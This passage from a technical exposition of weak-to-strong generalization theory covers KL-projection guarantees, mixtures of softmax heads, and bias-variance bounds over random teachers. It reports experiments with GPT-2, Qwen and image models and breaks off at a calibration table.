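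Csiszár treats the reverse-KL case, calls this minimizer the I-projection, and proves the Pythagorean inequality for any convex set of distributions. The inequality becomes an equality if the projection is an inner point, meaning that the line segment from any member of the set to the projection can be extended slightly past the projection without leaving the set. Csiszár also mentions that Chentsov had developed a geometry of the same divergence with the arguments reversed, and that their results hardly overlapped.

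The forward-KL case uses the reverse information projection. *Information Projections Revisited* (Csiszár and Matúš, 2003) treats both projections together, focusing on linear families, whose members have prescribed averages, and exponential families, which are linear in log-probabilities. According to *Minimization Problems Based on Relative α-Entropy II* (2014), reverse projections often involve exponential families, but the paper studies the more general log-convex families. These contain the rescaled geometric means of their members, as does a class that is convex in log-odds.

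| Class convex in | Training loss | Guarantee if the class contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Reverse, KL(s‖w) | KL(g‖s) ≤ KL(g‖w) − KL(s‖w) |
| Log-odds | Forward, KL(w‖s) | KL(s‖g) ≤ KL(w‖g) − KL(w‖s) |
| Probabilities | Forward, KL(w‖s) | KL(g‖s) ≤ KL(g‖w), but the gain can be smaller than the misfit |
| Log-odds | Reverse, KL(s‖w) | No guaranteed gain in either direction of KL |

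Only classes that are convex in probabilities have a cross-entropy guarantee. To get one for softmax heads, we have to change the class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju do this by averaging the probabilities of many heads. They also reverse the loss, but this is necessary only to guarantee that the gain is at least the misfit.

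## Mixtures of heads, and misfit measured against gain

A mixture of softmax heads is a weighted average of the probabilities that several heads compute from the same representation, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If we allow any number of heads, the mixtures form the smallest class that contains every single head and is convex in probabilities (the convex hull of the single heads). The reverse-KL theorem therefore applies to this class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju propose training a mixture instead of a single head and work out how the guarantee depends on the number of heads.

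For two classes and a finite number N of inputs, a predictor is a list of N probabilities, so by Carathéodory's theorem N + 1 heads are enough to form any mixture exactly. That is too many to be useful when N is the number of possible texts or images. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore fix a number of heads k, such as 100, and bound how far the gain can fall short of the misfit.

### The theorem for k heads

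Their Theorem 4.3 has two conditions. The first, realizability, requires that some single head on the student's representation produce the truth. The second, a regularization condition, requires that ρᵢ be finite for every class i. Here ρᵢ is the average over inputs of 1/p, where p is the smallest probability that any allowed head could give class i on that input.

Then for every k there is a δ above zero with the following property. If s is a mixture of k heads, and its training loss KL(s‖w) is within δ of the lowest value that k heads can approach, then

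CE(g, s) ≤ CE(g, w) − KL(s‖w) + O(1/√k).

With c classes, the error term is O(√(c/k)). As before, the teacher may be any function. Training adjusts both the heads and the mixing weights.

An error term is necessary because mixtures of exactly k heads do not form a convex class. The average of two such mixtures generally needs 2k heads. The realizability condition is stricter than the proof requires, since the argument also works if the truth is a mixture of heads.

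### Sampling heads from the ideal mixture

Let p be the projection of the teacher onto the full convex hull. This ideal mixture may contain a very large number of heads. The exact theorem applies to it and gives

KL(g‖p) ≤ KL(g‖w) − KL(p‖w).

The proof then replaces p with the trained student s, first in the misfit and then in the student's error.

For the misfit, Mulgund and Pabbaraju adapt an argument from Zeevi and Meir's 1997 work on density estimation. They draw k heads at random from the ideal mixture, choosing each with probability equal to its mixing weight, and average them with equal weights. The expected output of this random mixture is p on every input. The random mixture's training loss is its negative entropy plus a linear function of its probabilities. The linear part's expected value equals its value at p, so the expected excess loss over p is the expected negative entropy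 of the random mixture minus the negative entropy of p, a difference called a Jensen gap.

To bound the gap, note that negative entropy is a sum of terms z log z, whose second derivative is 1/z. Let aᵢ be the largest value of 1/fᵢ over all heads f on a given input. Subtracting ½aᵢz² from each term leaves a concave function, and Jensen's inequality then limits the gap to half the sum of aᵢ times the variance of the averaged probability. Averaging k independent draws divides the variance by k, and a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼. Therefore

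Jensen gap ≤ (1/8k) Σ aᵢ,

and averaging over inputs gives (1/8k) Σ ρᵢ. If the expected excess loss is no larger than this, at least one draw of k heads does as well, so the best mixture of k heads does too.

For example, suppose the ideal mixture gives equal weight to a head that outputs 0.9 and a head that outputs 0.1. The gap is 0.368 for one draw, 0.184 for two and 0.087 for four. The corresponding bounds are 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, which shrink at about the right rate but are roughly seven times too large.

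### From the training loss to the error

The second replacement uses the exact inequality again, with s in place of the truth:

KL(s‖p) ≤ KL(s‖w) − KL(p‖w).

The right side is the student's excess training loss, which the first step has just bounded. The student is therefore close to the ideal mixture, and what remains is to show that their errors are close as well. The difference KL(g‖s) − KL(g‖p) equals Σ gᵢ log(pᵢ/sᵢ), so it is at most the largest difference between log pᵢ and log sᵢ. Using Pinsker's inequality, Mulgund and Pabbaraju bound that difference by √(2 KL(s‖p)) divided by the smallest probability involved. The square root turns a bound of order 1/k on the training loss into one of order 1/√k on the error. Their total residual is

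(1/8k) Σ ρᵢ + (max ρᵢ)^(3/2) √(c/4k).

The last step of this proof has a gap. It replaces the inverse of the smallest probability on each input with ρᵢ, an average over inputs. But the average of a product can be larger than the product of the averages, and s may differ from p most on the inputs where heads can be most confident.

The theorem survives, because a sharper inequality closes the gap. Mulgund and Pabbaraju found numerically that, with two classes, the smallest probability could go inside the square root:

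|log pᵢ − log sᵢ| ≤ √(2 KL(s‖p)/smallest probability).

They left the proof to future work, but it follows, for any number of classes, from the argument that gave |gain| ≤ √(2 · misfit/γ) for standard cross-entropy. We then use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to average over inputs. Let M be the average over inputs of the largest aᵢ. M cannot exceed the sum of the ρᵢ, so it is finite whenever every ρᵢ is.

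We can also sharpen the Jensen gap, which equals the expected KL divergence of the random mixture from p. KL is at most Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, where z is the random mixture, and the probability that one randomly drawn head gives class i has a variance of at most pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The gap is therefore at most (c − 1)/k, however confident the heads are. For a student that minimizes its training loss over mixtures of k heads, the two improvements give

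gain ≥ KL(s‖w) − (c − 1)/k − √(2(c − 1)M/k).

### Confident heads and the hidden constant

The regularization condition rules out classes whose heads can become arbitrarily confident. A linear head with unrestricted weights can push a probability arbitrarily close to zero, which makes ρᵢ infinite. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest penalizing the squared weights. A strict limit on the weights satisfies the condition if the representation is bounded.

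Even a finite ρᵢ can be very large, because the inverse of a probability grows exponentially with the log-odds. In Example B, where a head multiplies a feature of 1 or 3 by a weight a, we can calculate the residual for different limits on a. With two classes and symmetric limits, M and both values of ρᵢ are the same.

| Largest absolute weight | M | Residual for k = 100, original proof | Residual for k = 100, sharper version |
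|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 3.1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 206 | 210 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4,063 | 18,300 | 9.0 |

The teacher's excess cross-entropy in Example B is 0.448, and no gain can be larger. With 100 heads, the original residual is above 0.448 in every row, and the sharper residual is below it only in the first row.

The number of classes also matters more than √(c/k) suggests. If c probabilities add up to 1, their inverses average at least c, so the largest ρᵢ is at least c. The second term of the original residual is therefore at least c²/(2√k). For 1,000 classes and 100 heads this is 50,000, while a model that gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of only 6.9. The sharper version still gives about 150. For tasks of this size, the theorem shows how the residual shrinks as we add heads, but the residual's value is not a useful estimate of the actual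 shortfall.

The two conditions also exclude each other if the correct answers are certain. The true function then gives some labels a probability of exactly zero, and any function class that contains it has an infinite ρᵢ. Most benchmarks with one correct answer per question are close to this case.

### What a mixture changes in Example B

In Example B, where the truth is 0.5 on both inputs, a single head trained on reverse KL ends up worse than its teacher. A mixture of two heads can match the teacher exactly. It puts 87% of the weight on the head with a = 1.69, which outputs 0.845 and 0.994, and 13% on the head with a = 0, which outputs 0.5 on both inputs. The mixture then outputs 0.80 and 0.93, as the teacher does, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. The student is no longer worse than its teacher, but it is no better either, even though its head with a = 0 is the true one.

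The result changes if we swap the teacher's outputs, making them 0.93 on the first input and 0.80 on the second. For every head in the class, the probability of "no" on the second input is at most 4/3 times that on the first, so the same bound holds for every mixture. The swapped teacher's ratio is 0.20/0.07, or about 2.9, so the teacher is outside the convex hull.

| Teacher's outputs | Student | Student's outputs | Misfit KL(s‖w) | Gain in cross-entropy |
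|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.93 | One head | 0.740 and 0.958 | 0.009 | −0.076 |
| 0.80 and 0.93 | Mixture | 0.800 and 0.930 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 and 0.80 | One head | 0.918 and 0.999 | 0.110 | −1.324 |
| 0.93 and 0.80 | Mixture | 0.890 and 0.853 | 0.010 | 0.041 |

The single head ends up much worse than the swapped teacher. It matches the first output closely and becomes almost certain on the second input, because the reverse KL penalty for near-certainty there is at most log(1/0.8) = 0.22. The mixture avoids this problem and improves on the teacher by four times its misfit. The mixture's outputs in the table are limits that training approaches as the weight of one head grows without bound.

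A mixture therefore helps when the teacher makes errors that no mixture of heads can express. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that Theorem 4.3 covers any regularized class of classifiers, including whole networks. But a richer class makes such errors rarer, because its hull is more likely to contain the teacher.

### A harder training problem

As with a single head, KL(s‖w) is not convex in the weights of the heads, although it is convex in the mixing weights when the heads are fixed. Theorem 4.3 requires a training loss close to the global minimum over all mixtures of k heads. A flat loss curve does not show how far the loss is from that minimum, and the theorem gives no value for δ.

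The starting point also matters. If all heads begin with the same weights and equal shares of the mixture, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the mixture remains equivalent to a single head. In their experiments on real data, Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained each mixture from ten random starting points and averaged the results.

Overfitting is less of a concern than one might expect from the number of parameters, because a class and its convex hull have the same Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class fits random labels. Theorem 4.3 itself has no term for sampling error.

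### Synthetic tasks

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first tested the theorem on synthetic classification tasks, using the design of Charikar and colleagues' regression experiment. The true representation again comes from a randomly initialized network and has 16 features. Each task is now a random softmax head on these features, with the exact class probabilities as labels. The teacher's 2-layer network and the student's 8-layer network both learned their representations from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each.

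The researchers then generated 100 new tasks. For each, they trained the teacher's head on 2,000 examples with true labels, using standard cross-entropy. The teacher labelled another 2,000 inputs, and the researchers trained a mixture of 100 heads on the student's representation to fit those labels, using reverse KL as the loss. They estimated the gain and the misfit KL(s‖w) on a third sample of 2,000 inputs. They repeated the experiment with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes.

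Gain and misfit were nearly equal in all four settings, though the points scattered more widely with 100 classes. The theorem guarantees only that the gain is not much smaller than the misfit. The Pythagorean theorem gives near-equality if the projection is an interior point of the class, or if all the predictions are close together.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju relate the wider scatter to the √(c/k) term, which rises from 0.14 with two classes to 1 with 100. This is possible, but a growing upper bound does not prove that the error grows for that reason. With 100 classes, each head also has about a hundred times as many weights to learn from the same 2,000 examples.

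The synthetic tasks suit the theorem in two ways. The labels are true probabilities, so the theorem's conditions don't conflict as they do when the answers are certain. The student has to learn its representation, but the true one comes from a similar kind of network, so realizability should hold approximately.

### Language and image tasks

For language, the teacher was the smallest GPT-2 model, and the students were GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. The four datasets came from the code that Burns and colleagues released:

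- BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage
- SciQ, science exam questions
- CosmosQA, reading questions that require common sense
- Amazon Polarity, positive and negative product reviews

Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out a fifth dataset, on human preferences between chatbot replies, because Burns and colleagues' results on it were extremely noisy. They trained the teacher's head on half of each training set and used its predictions on the other half as labels. The student was a mixture of 100 heads, with a penalty on the squared weights to help meet the regularization condition. The pretrained representations stayed fixed.

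For images, the teacher was AlexNet, a network from 2012. The students were two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, with representations learned without labels by a method called DINO. The datasets were CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000.

Every language student had a lower test loss than its teacher. On all six datasets, the student with the larger misfit also had the lower test loss. Accuracy rose with the misfit on both image datasets and never fell on three of the four language datasets. On ImageNet, the ViT-B/8 student was more accurate than the one Burns and colleagues trained, which reached 64.2%, but the two setups differ in the loss and the number of heads.

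The link between misfit and loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because each dataset provides only two or three students, and differences in the quality of their representations could explain the trends in both. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of teacher and student, they found that a bad representation also produces a large misfit but raises the loss. Misfit can therefore help rank students only if we already have reason to think their representations are good enough.

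### Varying the number of heads

To test the role of k, Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained the largest student for each dataset with 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. On every dataset except ImageNet, the amount by which misfit exceeded gain shrank as k increased, though later increases made little difference. They suspect ImageNet is an exception because it has so many classes that the factor c dominates the error term when k is at most 100.

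The levelling off is compatible with the theorem, because a quantity proportional to 1/√k falls by 68% between k = 1 and k = 10, but by only 4% of its original value between k = 50 and k = 100.

Adding heads enlarges the class, which lowers the smallest possible misfit. This alone can shrink the difference between misfit and gain, so a smaller difference does not necessarily mean a better student. In Example B, moving from one head to two eliminates the difference, but the gain only rises from negative to zero.

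### Why misfit exceeded gain on real data

On the real datasets, the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, as in Charikar and colleagues' molecular experiments with squared loss.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's main explanation is that realizability fails. They also trained the students on true labels, and a sizeable test loss remained. This is good evidence that the students were far from the truth, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from the limits of the class. Part of it may come from the finite training set or the penalty on the weights, and part may be the entropy of the labels, which no model can remove.

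They then repeated the comparison using the predictions of the best strong model f, which was trained on true labels, in place of the truth. They measured the losses of both teacher and student against f. Gain and misfit were now much closer to each other, similar to the synthetic results.

A short calculation shows what this replacement does. The gain against the truth is Σ gᵢ log(sᵢ/wᵢ), and the gain against f is Σ fᵢ log(sᵢ/wᵢ), both averaged over inputs. Hence

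misfit − gain = (misfit − gain against f) + Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ) log(sᵢ/wᵢ).

The first bracket contains any shortfall from imperfect optimization or from using only 100 heads. The check shows that it was small, which was not guaranteed because the training problem is not convex. So most of the discrepancy must come from the last term, and thus from the difference between the true labels and the best strong model. This supports Mulgund and Pabbaraju's explanation.

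The exact inequality holds for every member of a convex class, so if a head with random weights replaced f, the gain against it would still be at least the misfit. The check therefore doesn't test whether the student moved closer to the truth. In Example A with true probabilities of 0.62 and 0.78, for instance, the reverse-KL student's gain against the best constant equals its misfit, but the student is slightly worse than its teacher when measured against the truth.

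Theorem 4.3 has no term for a truth outside the class, but we can add the term √(2ε) log(1/γ) derived earlier for reverse KL, where ε now measures how far the truth is from the closest mixture. Training for longer does not reduce this part of the shortfall, and adding heads reduces it only if they bring the class closer to the truth.

### Later tests

Xu and colleagues include mixtures in their objection to misfit theories that rely on convexity. Their experiments are closer to practice because they finetuned every parameter of the students, which were GPT-2 models and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. But they did not repeat the experiment with k heads, so their results don't show whether a mixture's misfit would follow its gain as closely if training also changed the representation.

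Average misfit also does not show which examples the student and teacher disagree on. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues connect misfit theory to practical post-training and focus on students that become confidently wrong in their teacher's blind spots. They argue that these failures depend on how confidence and uncertainty are distributed across examples, as well as on whether the two models disagree.

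## Bounds without convexity, by averaging over random teachers

The guarantees so far compare a student with one fixed teacher, and the strongest of them require a class that is convex on the right scale. Xu and colleagues avoid this requirement by averaging over possible training runs. A different sample of labelled examples or a different random seed would have produced a different teacher, and therefore a different student. If we average the errors over these outcomes, the gain is at least the misfit minus an explicit residual, whatever the student's class. The residual depends on how far the student is from an average of the teachers that could have produced it.

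### Two means and two decompositions

For a Bregman divergence, there are two natural ways to average a random prediction X. The ordinary mean, E[X], averages the predictions. The dual mean, E\*[X], averages the slopes ∇ψ(X) and converts the result back into a prediction. For KL, the dual mean averages log-probabilities and normalizes, which gives the geometric mean that the reverse-KL student computed in Example A. The name "dual mean" comes from *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (Adlam, Gupta and colleagues, 2022).

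Each mean belongs to one argument of the divergence. For any fixed y,

E[D(y, X)] = D(y, E\*[X]) + E[D(E\*[X], X)]

E[D(X, y)] = D(E[X], y) + E[D(X, E[X])].

The first term on the right is the bias, the error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance, the average divergence between the mean and the individual predictions, and it does not depend on y. For squared loss the two means coincide, and both lines reduce to the textbook bias-variance decomposition.

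Both lines follow from the three-point identity. Applying it to y, E\*[X] and X gives the first line plus the term ⟨∇ψ(E\*[X]) − ∇ψ(X), y − E\*[X]⟩. The average of ∇ψ(X) is ∇ψ(E\*[X]) by definition, so this term averages to zero. Pfau (2025) proves both lines in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* and traces earlier versions to work on exponential families in 2000 and on scoring rules in 2005.

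For example, suppose a single input has a true probability of 0.7, and half of the possible teachers output 0.5 while the other half output 0.8. These are the numbers from Example A, but here they vary between teachers instead of between inputs.

| Measure of error | Mean teacher | Average teacher error | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(g‖w) | Dual mean, 0.667 | 0.0552 | 0.0025 | 0.0527 |
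| KL(w‖g) | Ordinary mean, 0.650 | 0.0565 | 0.0058 | 0.0507 |

### The theorem

Many teachers w could have led to a given trained student s, some with higher probability than others. Xu and colleagues call the distribution of teachers given s the posterior distribution of the teacher, and its mean the posterior mean teacher. The mean has an ordinary version, m = E[w | s], and a dual version, m\* = E\*[w | s].

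We start again from the three-point identity:

D(g, w) = D(g, s) + D(s, w) + ⟨∇ψ(s) − ∇ψ(w), g − s⟩.

Now average over the teachers compatible with s. The truth and the student stay fixed, so only ∇ψ(w) changes in the last term, and its average is ∇ψ(m\*). Averaging over students as well and rearranging gives

E[D(g, s)] = E[D(g, w)] − E[D(s, w)] + E⟨∇ψ(m\*) − ∇ψ(s), g − s⟩.

Xu and colleagues reach the same equation by applying the bias-variance decomposition twice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most the product of two root-mean-square distances, which they call ε₁. If we start from D(w, g) instead, the same steps give a second inequality, with a residual ε₂. Together the two inequalities are their Theorem 4.1:

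E[D(g, s)] ≤ E[D(g, w)] − E[D(s, w)] + ε₁

E[D(s, g)] ≤ E[D(w, g)] − E[D(w, s)] + ε₂.

| Residual | Distance from student to truth | Distance from student to posterior mean teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ε₁ | Between g and s | Between the slopes of m\* and s |
| ε₂ | Between the slopes of g and s | Between m and s |

When the divergence is KL, the first inequality pairs error and misfit as in the reverse-KL theorem, and the second pairs them as in the theorem for softmax heads.

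The student's class may have any shape and need not contain the truth or the posterior mean teacher. The student doesn't have to minimize a loss either, so the theorem also covers students that have learned nothing from their teachers. Suppose the student in the example above is a second teacher, drawn independently from the same distribution. It is no better than the first on average, so the expected gain is zero. Under squared loss, the two models differ by 0.3 half of the time, so the expected misfit is 0.045. The residual is slightly larger, at 0.047, so the theorem allows a small loss, which is consistent with the expected gain of zero. Because the misfit is large even though the student learned nothing, all the information about whether it improved is in the residual.

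### What an ideal student removes

The residual ε₁ vanishes if the student equals the dual posterior mean teacher on every input. Corollary 4.1 then gives an exact result:

expected gain = E[D(m\*, w)].

The gain is the variance of the teachers that are compatible with the student, and does not depend on the truth. The same holds for error in the other direction if the student equals m. In the example, a student that outputs 0.667 regardless of its teacher has an average gain of 0.0527 in cross-entropy. If the true probability is 0.2 instead of 0.7, the teachers' average excess cross-entropy is 0.512 and the student's is 0.460, and the gain is again 0.0527.

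Averaging cancels the errors on which teachers differ but keeps those they share. In the second case, both teachers put the probability far too high, and so does their mean. The guarantee also applies only to the average over teachers. A student that outputs 0.667 is much worse than the teacher that outputs 0.5, which has an excess cross-entropy of 0.193.

Adlam and colleagues prove a law of total variance that makes the accounting precise. The total variance of the teachers equals the average variance of the teachers compatible with each student, plus the variance of the posterior mean teacher from one student to another. Combined with the decomposition above, this splits the average teacher's error into three parts:

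- the error of the overall mean teacher, which an ideal student keeps
- the variation between teachers that an ideal student has absorbed, which it also keeps
- the variation that has left no trace in the student, which it removes

The theorem makes no assumption about the student's class, but a student can equal the posterior mean teacher only if its class contains that function. It may not, because an average of models is often a different kind of model. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, mentions decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single split, and an average of several stumps is generally not a stump. For softmax heads on one shared representation, the dual mean is another such head, but the ordinary mean usually is not. A teacher normally has its own representation, though, so even the dual mean may be outside the student's class.

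### A single fixed teacher

In practice, there is usually one teacher and one student. If we treat the teacher as fixed, it is the only teacher compatible with the student, so the posterior mean teacher is the teacher itself. The residual then contains the distance between student and teacher. If the student still has some error, the residual is zero only when the misfit is zero, and then the guaranteed gain is zero too.

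For squared loss the bound becomes

gain ≥ misfit − 2√(student error × misfit).

This is the triangle inequality in another form, and it holds for any three functions. It guarantees a gain only if the misfit is more than four times the student's error. In Example A, the student's error is 0.0025 and the misfit is 0.0225, so the bound is 0.0075, a third of the actual gain. Estimating the student's error also requires true labels.

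The projection theorem gives the full 0.0225 here because it uses more information. Xu and colleagues note that their exact equation, before the Cauchy–Schwarz step, recovers Charikar and colleagues' theorem, because the inner-product term is at most zero when the student is the projection onto a convex class that contains the truth. In Example A the term is exactly zero, because the fixed teacher's errors cancel between the two inputs. Cauchy–Schwarz ignores the term's sign and replaces the term with 0.015.

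Randomness in the teacher doesn't help if the student's weights reveal which teacher labelled its data, because each student is then compatible with only one teacher, as in the fixed-teacher case. A student trained on many examples receives a lot of information about its teacher, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if training loses some of it.

### Ridge regression

For squared loss, the student's distance from the posterior mean teacher has a simple form:

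E‖s − m‖² = expected misfit − average variance of the compatible teachers.

The misfit cannot fall below the variance. If the two are equal, the residual is zero and the gain equals the remaining misfit. Xu and colleagues give an example in which this happens as the student grows.

The teacher is a linear function with d weights, each drawn independently with variance B. Inputs are Gaussian, with a variance of 1/d in each of the d directions. The student passes each input through a fixed random matrix to obtain d′ features, then trains a linear head on n inputs labelled by the teacher. The training loss is squared error plus a ridge penalty, a constant η times the sum of the squared head weights. As d grows, n/d approaches a constant γ₂ between 0 and 1, and d′/d goes to infinity. Xu and colleagues prove that

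expected misfit → B(1 − γ₂) and ε₂ → 0.

The n inputs span n of the d directions. In these directions, the labels determine the teacher's weights, and the student copies them. In the other directions, the labels contain no information, and the student's weights stay at zero. These unseen directions make up a share 1 − γ₂ of the total, so they contribute B(1 − γ₂) to the misfit, where B is the teacher's variance. The student removes this part of the variance and inherits the remaining Bγ₂. In Xu and colleagues' setting, compatible teachers' predictions from the unseen directions average to zero in the limit, so the posterior mean teacher would also predict zero from them.

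The student has to be wide for two reasons. A wide random matrix treats all directions almost equally. It also amplifies the inputs, so the fixed penalty η acts like a penalty of η·d/d′ and becomes negligible. The expected misfit falls toward its limit as the student widens. Xu and colleagues therefore caution that a larger student makes a gain more certain but not necessarily larger.

Unlike in the projection theorem, the gain here comes entirely from the shortage of labels. The wide student can represent every linear function, including its teacher, so with enough labels it would copy the teacher exactly and gain nothing.

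The example also depends on an assumption about the teachers' mean weights. Xu and colleagues bound the total length of the mean weight vector while d grows, so its contribution to the prediction on a typical input vanishes. The teachers then have almost no signal in common, and a student can hardly go wrong by predicting zero in the unseen directions. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that the mean weights are the true ones and that the true function has an average squared output of μ. The teacher's error is still B, but the student now loses the true signal in the unseen directions along with the noise. Its error is Bγ₂ + μ(1 − γ₂), which gives

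gain = (B − μ)(1 − γ₂) and misfit = (B + μ)(1 − γ₂).

With B = 1 and γ₂ = 0.3, the values are as follows.

| True signal μ | Teacher error | Student error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.35 | −0.35 | 1.75 |

As the signal grows, the misfit rises and the gain falls. The student beats its teacher only if the teacher's noise exceeds the signal, and few people would use such a teacher. The ridge regression proof that the residual can vanish therefore covers an extreme case.

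Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a related case with more realistic inputs, whose variance differs between directions and falls off as a power law. Their teacher and student have the same size and training rule, with no penalty or early stopping. The student can still outperform the teacher, so a gain doesn't require a larger student. The gain is possible because a limited number of teacher labels confines the student's weights to the span of its training inputs. The student loses too much signal if it has too few labels, and picks up the teacher's noise if it has too many. If the variances fall off slowly, with an exponent of at most 2, the student outperforms the teacher whenever it has fewer labels than weights. If they fall off faster, it does so only for some numbers of labels, which can form two separate ranges.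 Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which additional teacher labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

Nobody has proved a counterpart of the ridge result for cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues conjecture that large students also approach the posterior mean teacher under asymmetric divergences such as KL. They say the main obstacle is the lack of a theory of double descent for cross-entropy. The squared-loss analysis relies on existing results about double descent, the pattern in which test error rises with model size and then falls again.

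### Ensembles and student size

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on language models by replacing the single teacher with an ensemble. They finetuned several copies of one pretrained model on separate data, took the dual mean of their predictions, and trained students on the result. The ensemble was a substitute for the posterior mean teacher, which nobody can compute for a real network.

| | Amazon Polarity | Twitter Sentiment |
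|---|---|---|
| Separate subsets | 5 | 3 |
| Examples per subset | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Random seeds | 4 | 5 |

Xu and colleagues used half of each subset to train a teacher and the other half to train its student. The smallest GPT-2 model taught GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL, and Qwen-1.8B taught Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B. On Amazon Polarity, ensemble labels consistently led to a lower test loss than labels from a single teacher, mostly by reducing the variance. The choice of labels made less difference for larger students. Larger students also had lower bias, though bias stayed much higher than variance throughout. However, Qwen-7B ended with a lower loss than Qwen-14B. They suggest that the 14B model may have reduced the misfit too far.

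These results are compatible with the theory but test it only indirectly. An ensemble uses more true labels than any one teacher (on Amazon Polarity, 25,000 for five teachers compared with 5,000 for one), and better labels would help a student under almost any theory. The ensemble also averages over all teachers, not just those compatible with a particular student. The difference in loss may also shrink because a large pretrained student depends less on the quality of its labels. A more direct test would compare the predictions of a student trained on one teacher's labels with those of the ensemble.

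Adlam and colleagues prove that if an experiment holds a source of randomness fixed, the estimated bias is too high and the estimated variance too low by the same amount. Xu and colleagues started all models of a given type from the same pretrained weights, so any error due to the particular pretraining run counts as bias rather than variance.

The choice of mean also matters for an ensemble. Adlam and colleagues show that averaging log-probabilities leaves the bias unchanged and never increases the variance, whereas averaging probabilities can raise or lower the bias. The dual mean therefore suits the theory, but it may not work best in practice. In *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022), both methods reduced the variance of image classifiers by similar amounts, but averaging probabilities also reduced the bias and gave the lower loss.

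### Why the argument needs Bregman divergences

Xu and colleagues' argument requires a loss whose average splits into a bias and a variance that does not depend on the truth. Heskes considers continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only when prediction and label agree. He proves that the only such losses that split this way are Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences after an invertible change of variables. Among symmetric losses, only squared distance qualifies, up to such a change.

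Heskes proves this by varying a set of predictions while keeping their central prediction fixed. The bias then stays the same, so the expected loss and the variance must change by equal amounts, whatever the label. This is possible only if the label and prediction interact through a dot product of a function of the label and a function of the prediction. In D(g, w), that dot product is ⟨∇ψ(w), g⟩, which is why averaging over teachers could replace ∇ψ(w) with a mean that works for every truth.

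Both directions of KL meet the condition. The divergences that interpolate between them, such as the squared Hellinger distance, fail it for probabilities that must add up to 1. Absolute error and the 0-1 loss, which counts wrong answers, also fail it.

No measure of the teachers' disagreement alone can determine the gain in accuracy. Suppose that 60% of the possible teachers answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no", and that the student gives the majority answer. If "yes" is correct, the expected accuracy rises from 60% for the teachers to 100% for the student. If "no" is correct, the teachers disagree just as much, but the expected accuracy falls from 40% to zero.

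## How the loss shapes the student's confidence and calibration

A student can lower its cross-entropy by giving better answers or by giving probabilities that better match how often its answers are right. Students trained with forward KL, reverse KL or reverse cross-entropy can give the same answers with very different confidence.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, across the inputs where it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the correct answer should be "yes" 80% of the time. A calibrated model can still give poor answers. If it outputs the overall frequency of "yes" on every input, it is calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish one input from another.

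The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). We sort predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the model's preferred answer, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. As *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) defines it,

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 of them right (80%), and it answers the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

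Bins are necessary because real models rarely output exactly the same confidence twice. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, warn that binned estimates work poorly with more than two classes and are often inconsistent, meaning they may not approach the true value even with unlimited data.

In our examples we know the true probabilities, so we don't need bins. The calibration error is the average gap between the output and c, the true frequency of "yes" among inputs with that output. In Example A, where the true probability is 0.7, the teacher's outputs of 0.5 and 0.8 have a calibration error of 0.15.

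Calibration accounts for part of a student's excess cross-entropy. Averaged over inputs,

KL(g‖s) = KL(c‖s) + KL(g‖c).

Replacing each output with c would remove KL(c‖s), the loss from miscalibration. No such replacement can remove KL(g‖c), the loss from giving the same output to inputs with different true probabilities.

ECE and cross-entropy can still move in opposite directions, because ECE averages absolute gaps and doesn't specially penalize near-certainty. In Example B, the student trained on forward KL has a lower ECE than its teacher (0.342 compared with 0.365) but a higher cross-entropy.

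### What each loss makes of inconsistent labels

Suppose the student cannot tell the inputs in some group apart, but can output any single probability s for the whole group. The teacher gives these inputs different labels w. The slope of each training loss with respect to s shows which value of s the student learns.

| Training loss | Slope of the loss | Student's output |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | (s − average w)/(s(1 − s)) | Average probability |
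| Reverse KL | log-odds of s − average log-odds of w | Probability with the average log-odds |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −(average log-odds of w) | 0 or 1, depending on the sign |

Reverse cross-entropy is linear in s, so minimizing it pushes the student's output to one end of its range unless the average log-odds are exactly zero. In that case, every output has the same loss.

In Example A, the results are as follows.

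| | Output | Calibration error | Excess cross-entropy, KL(g‖·) |
|---|---|---|---|
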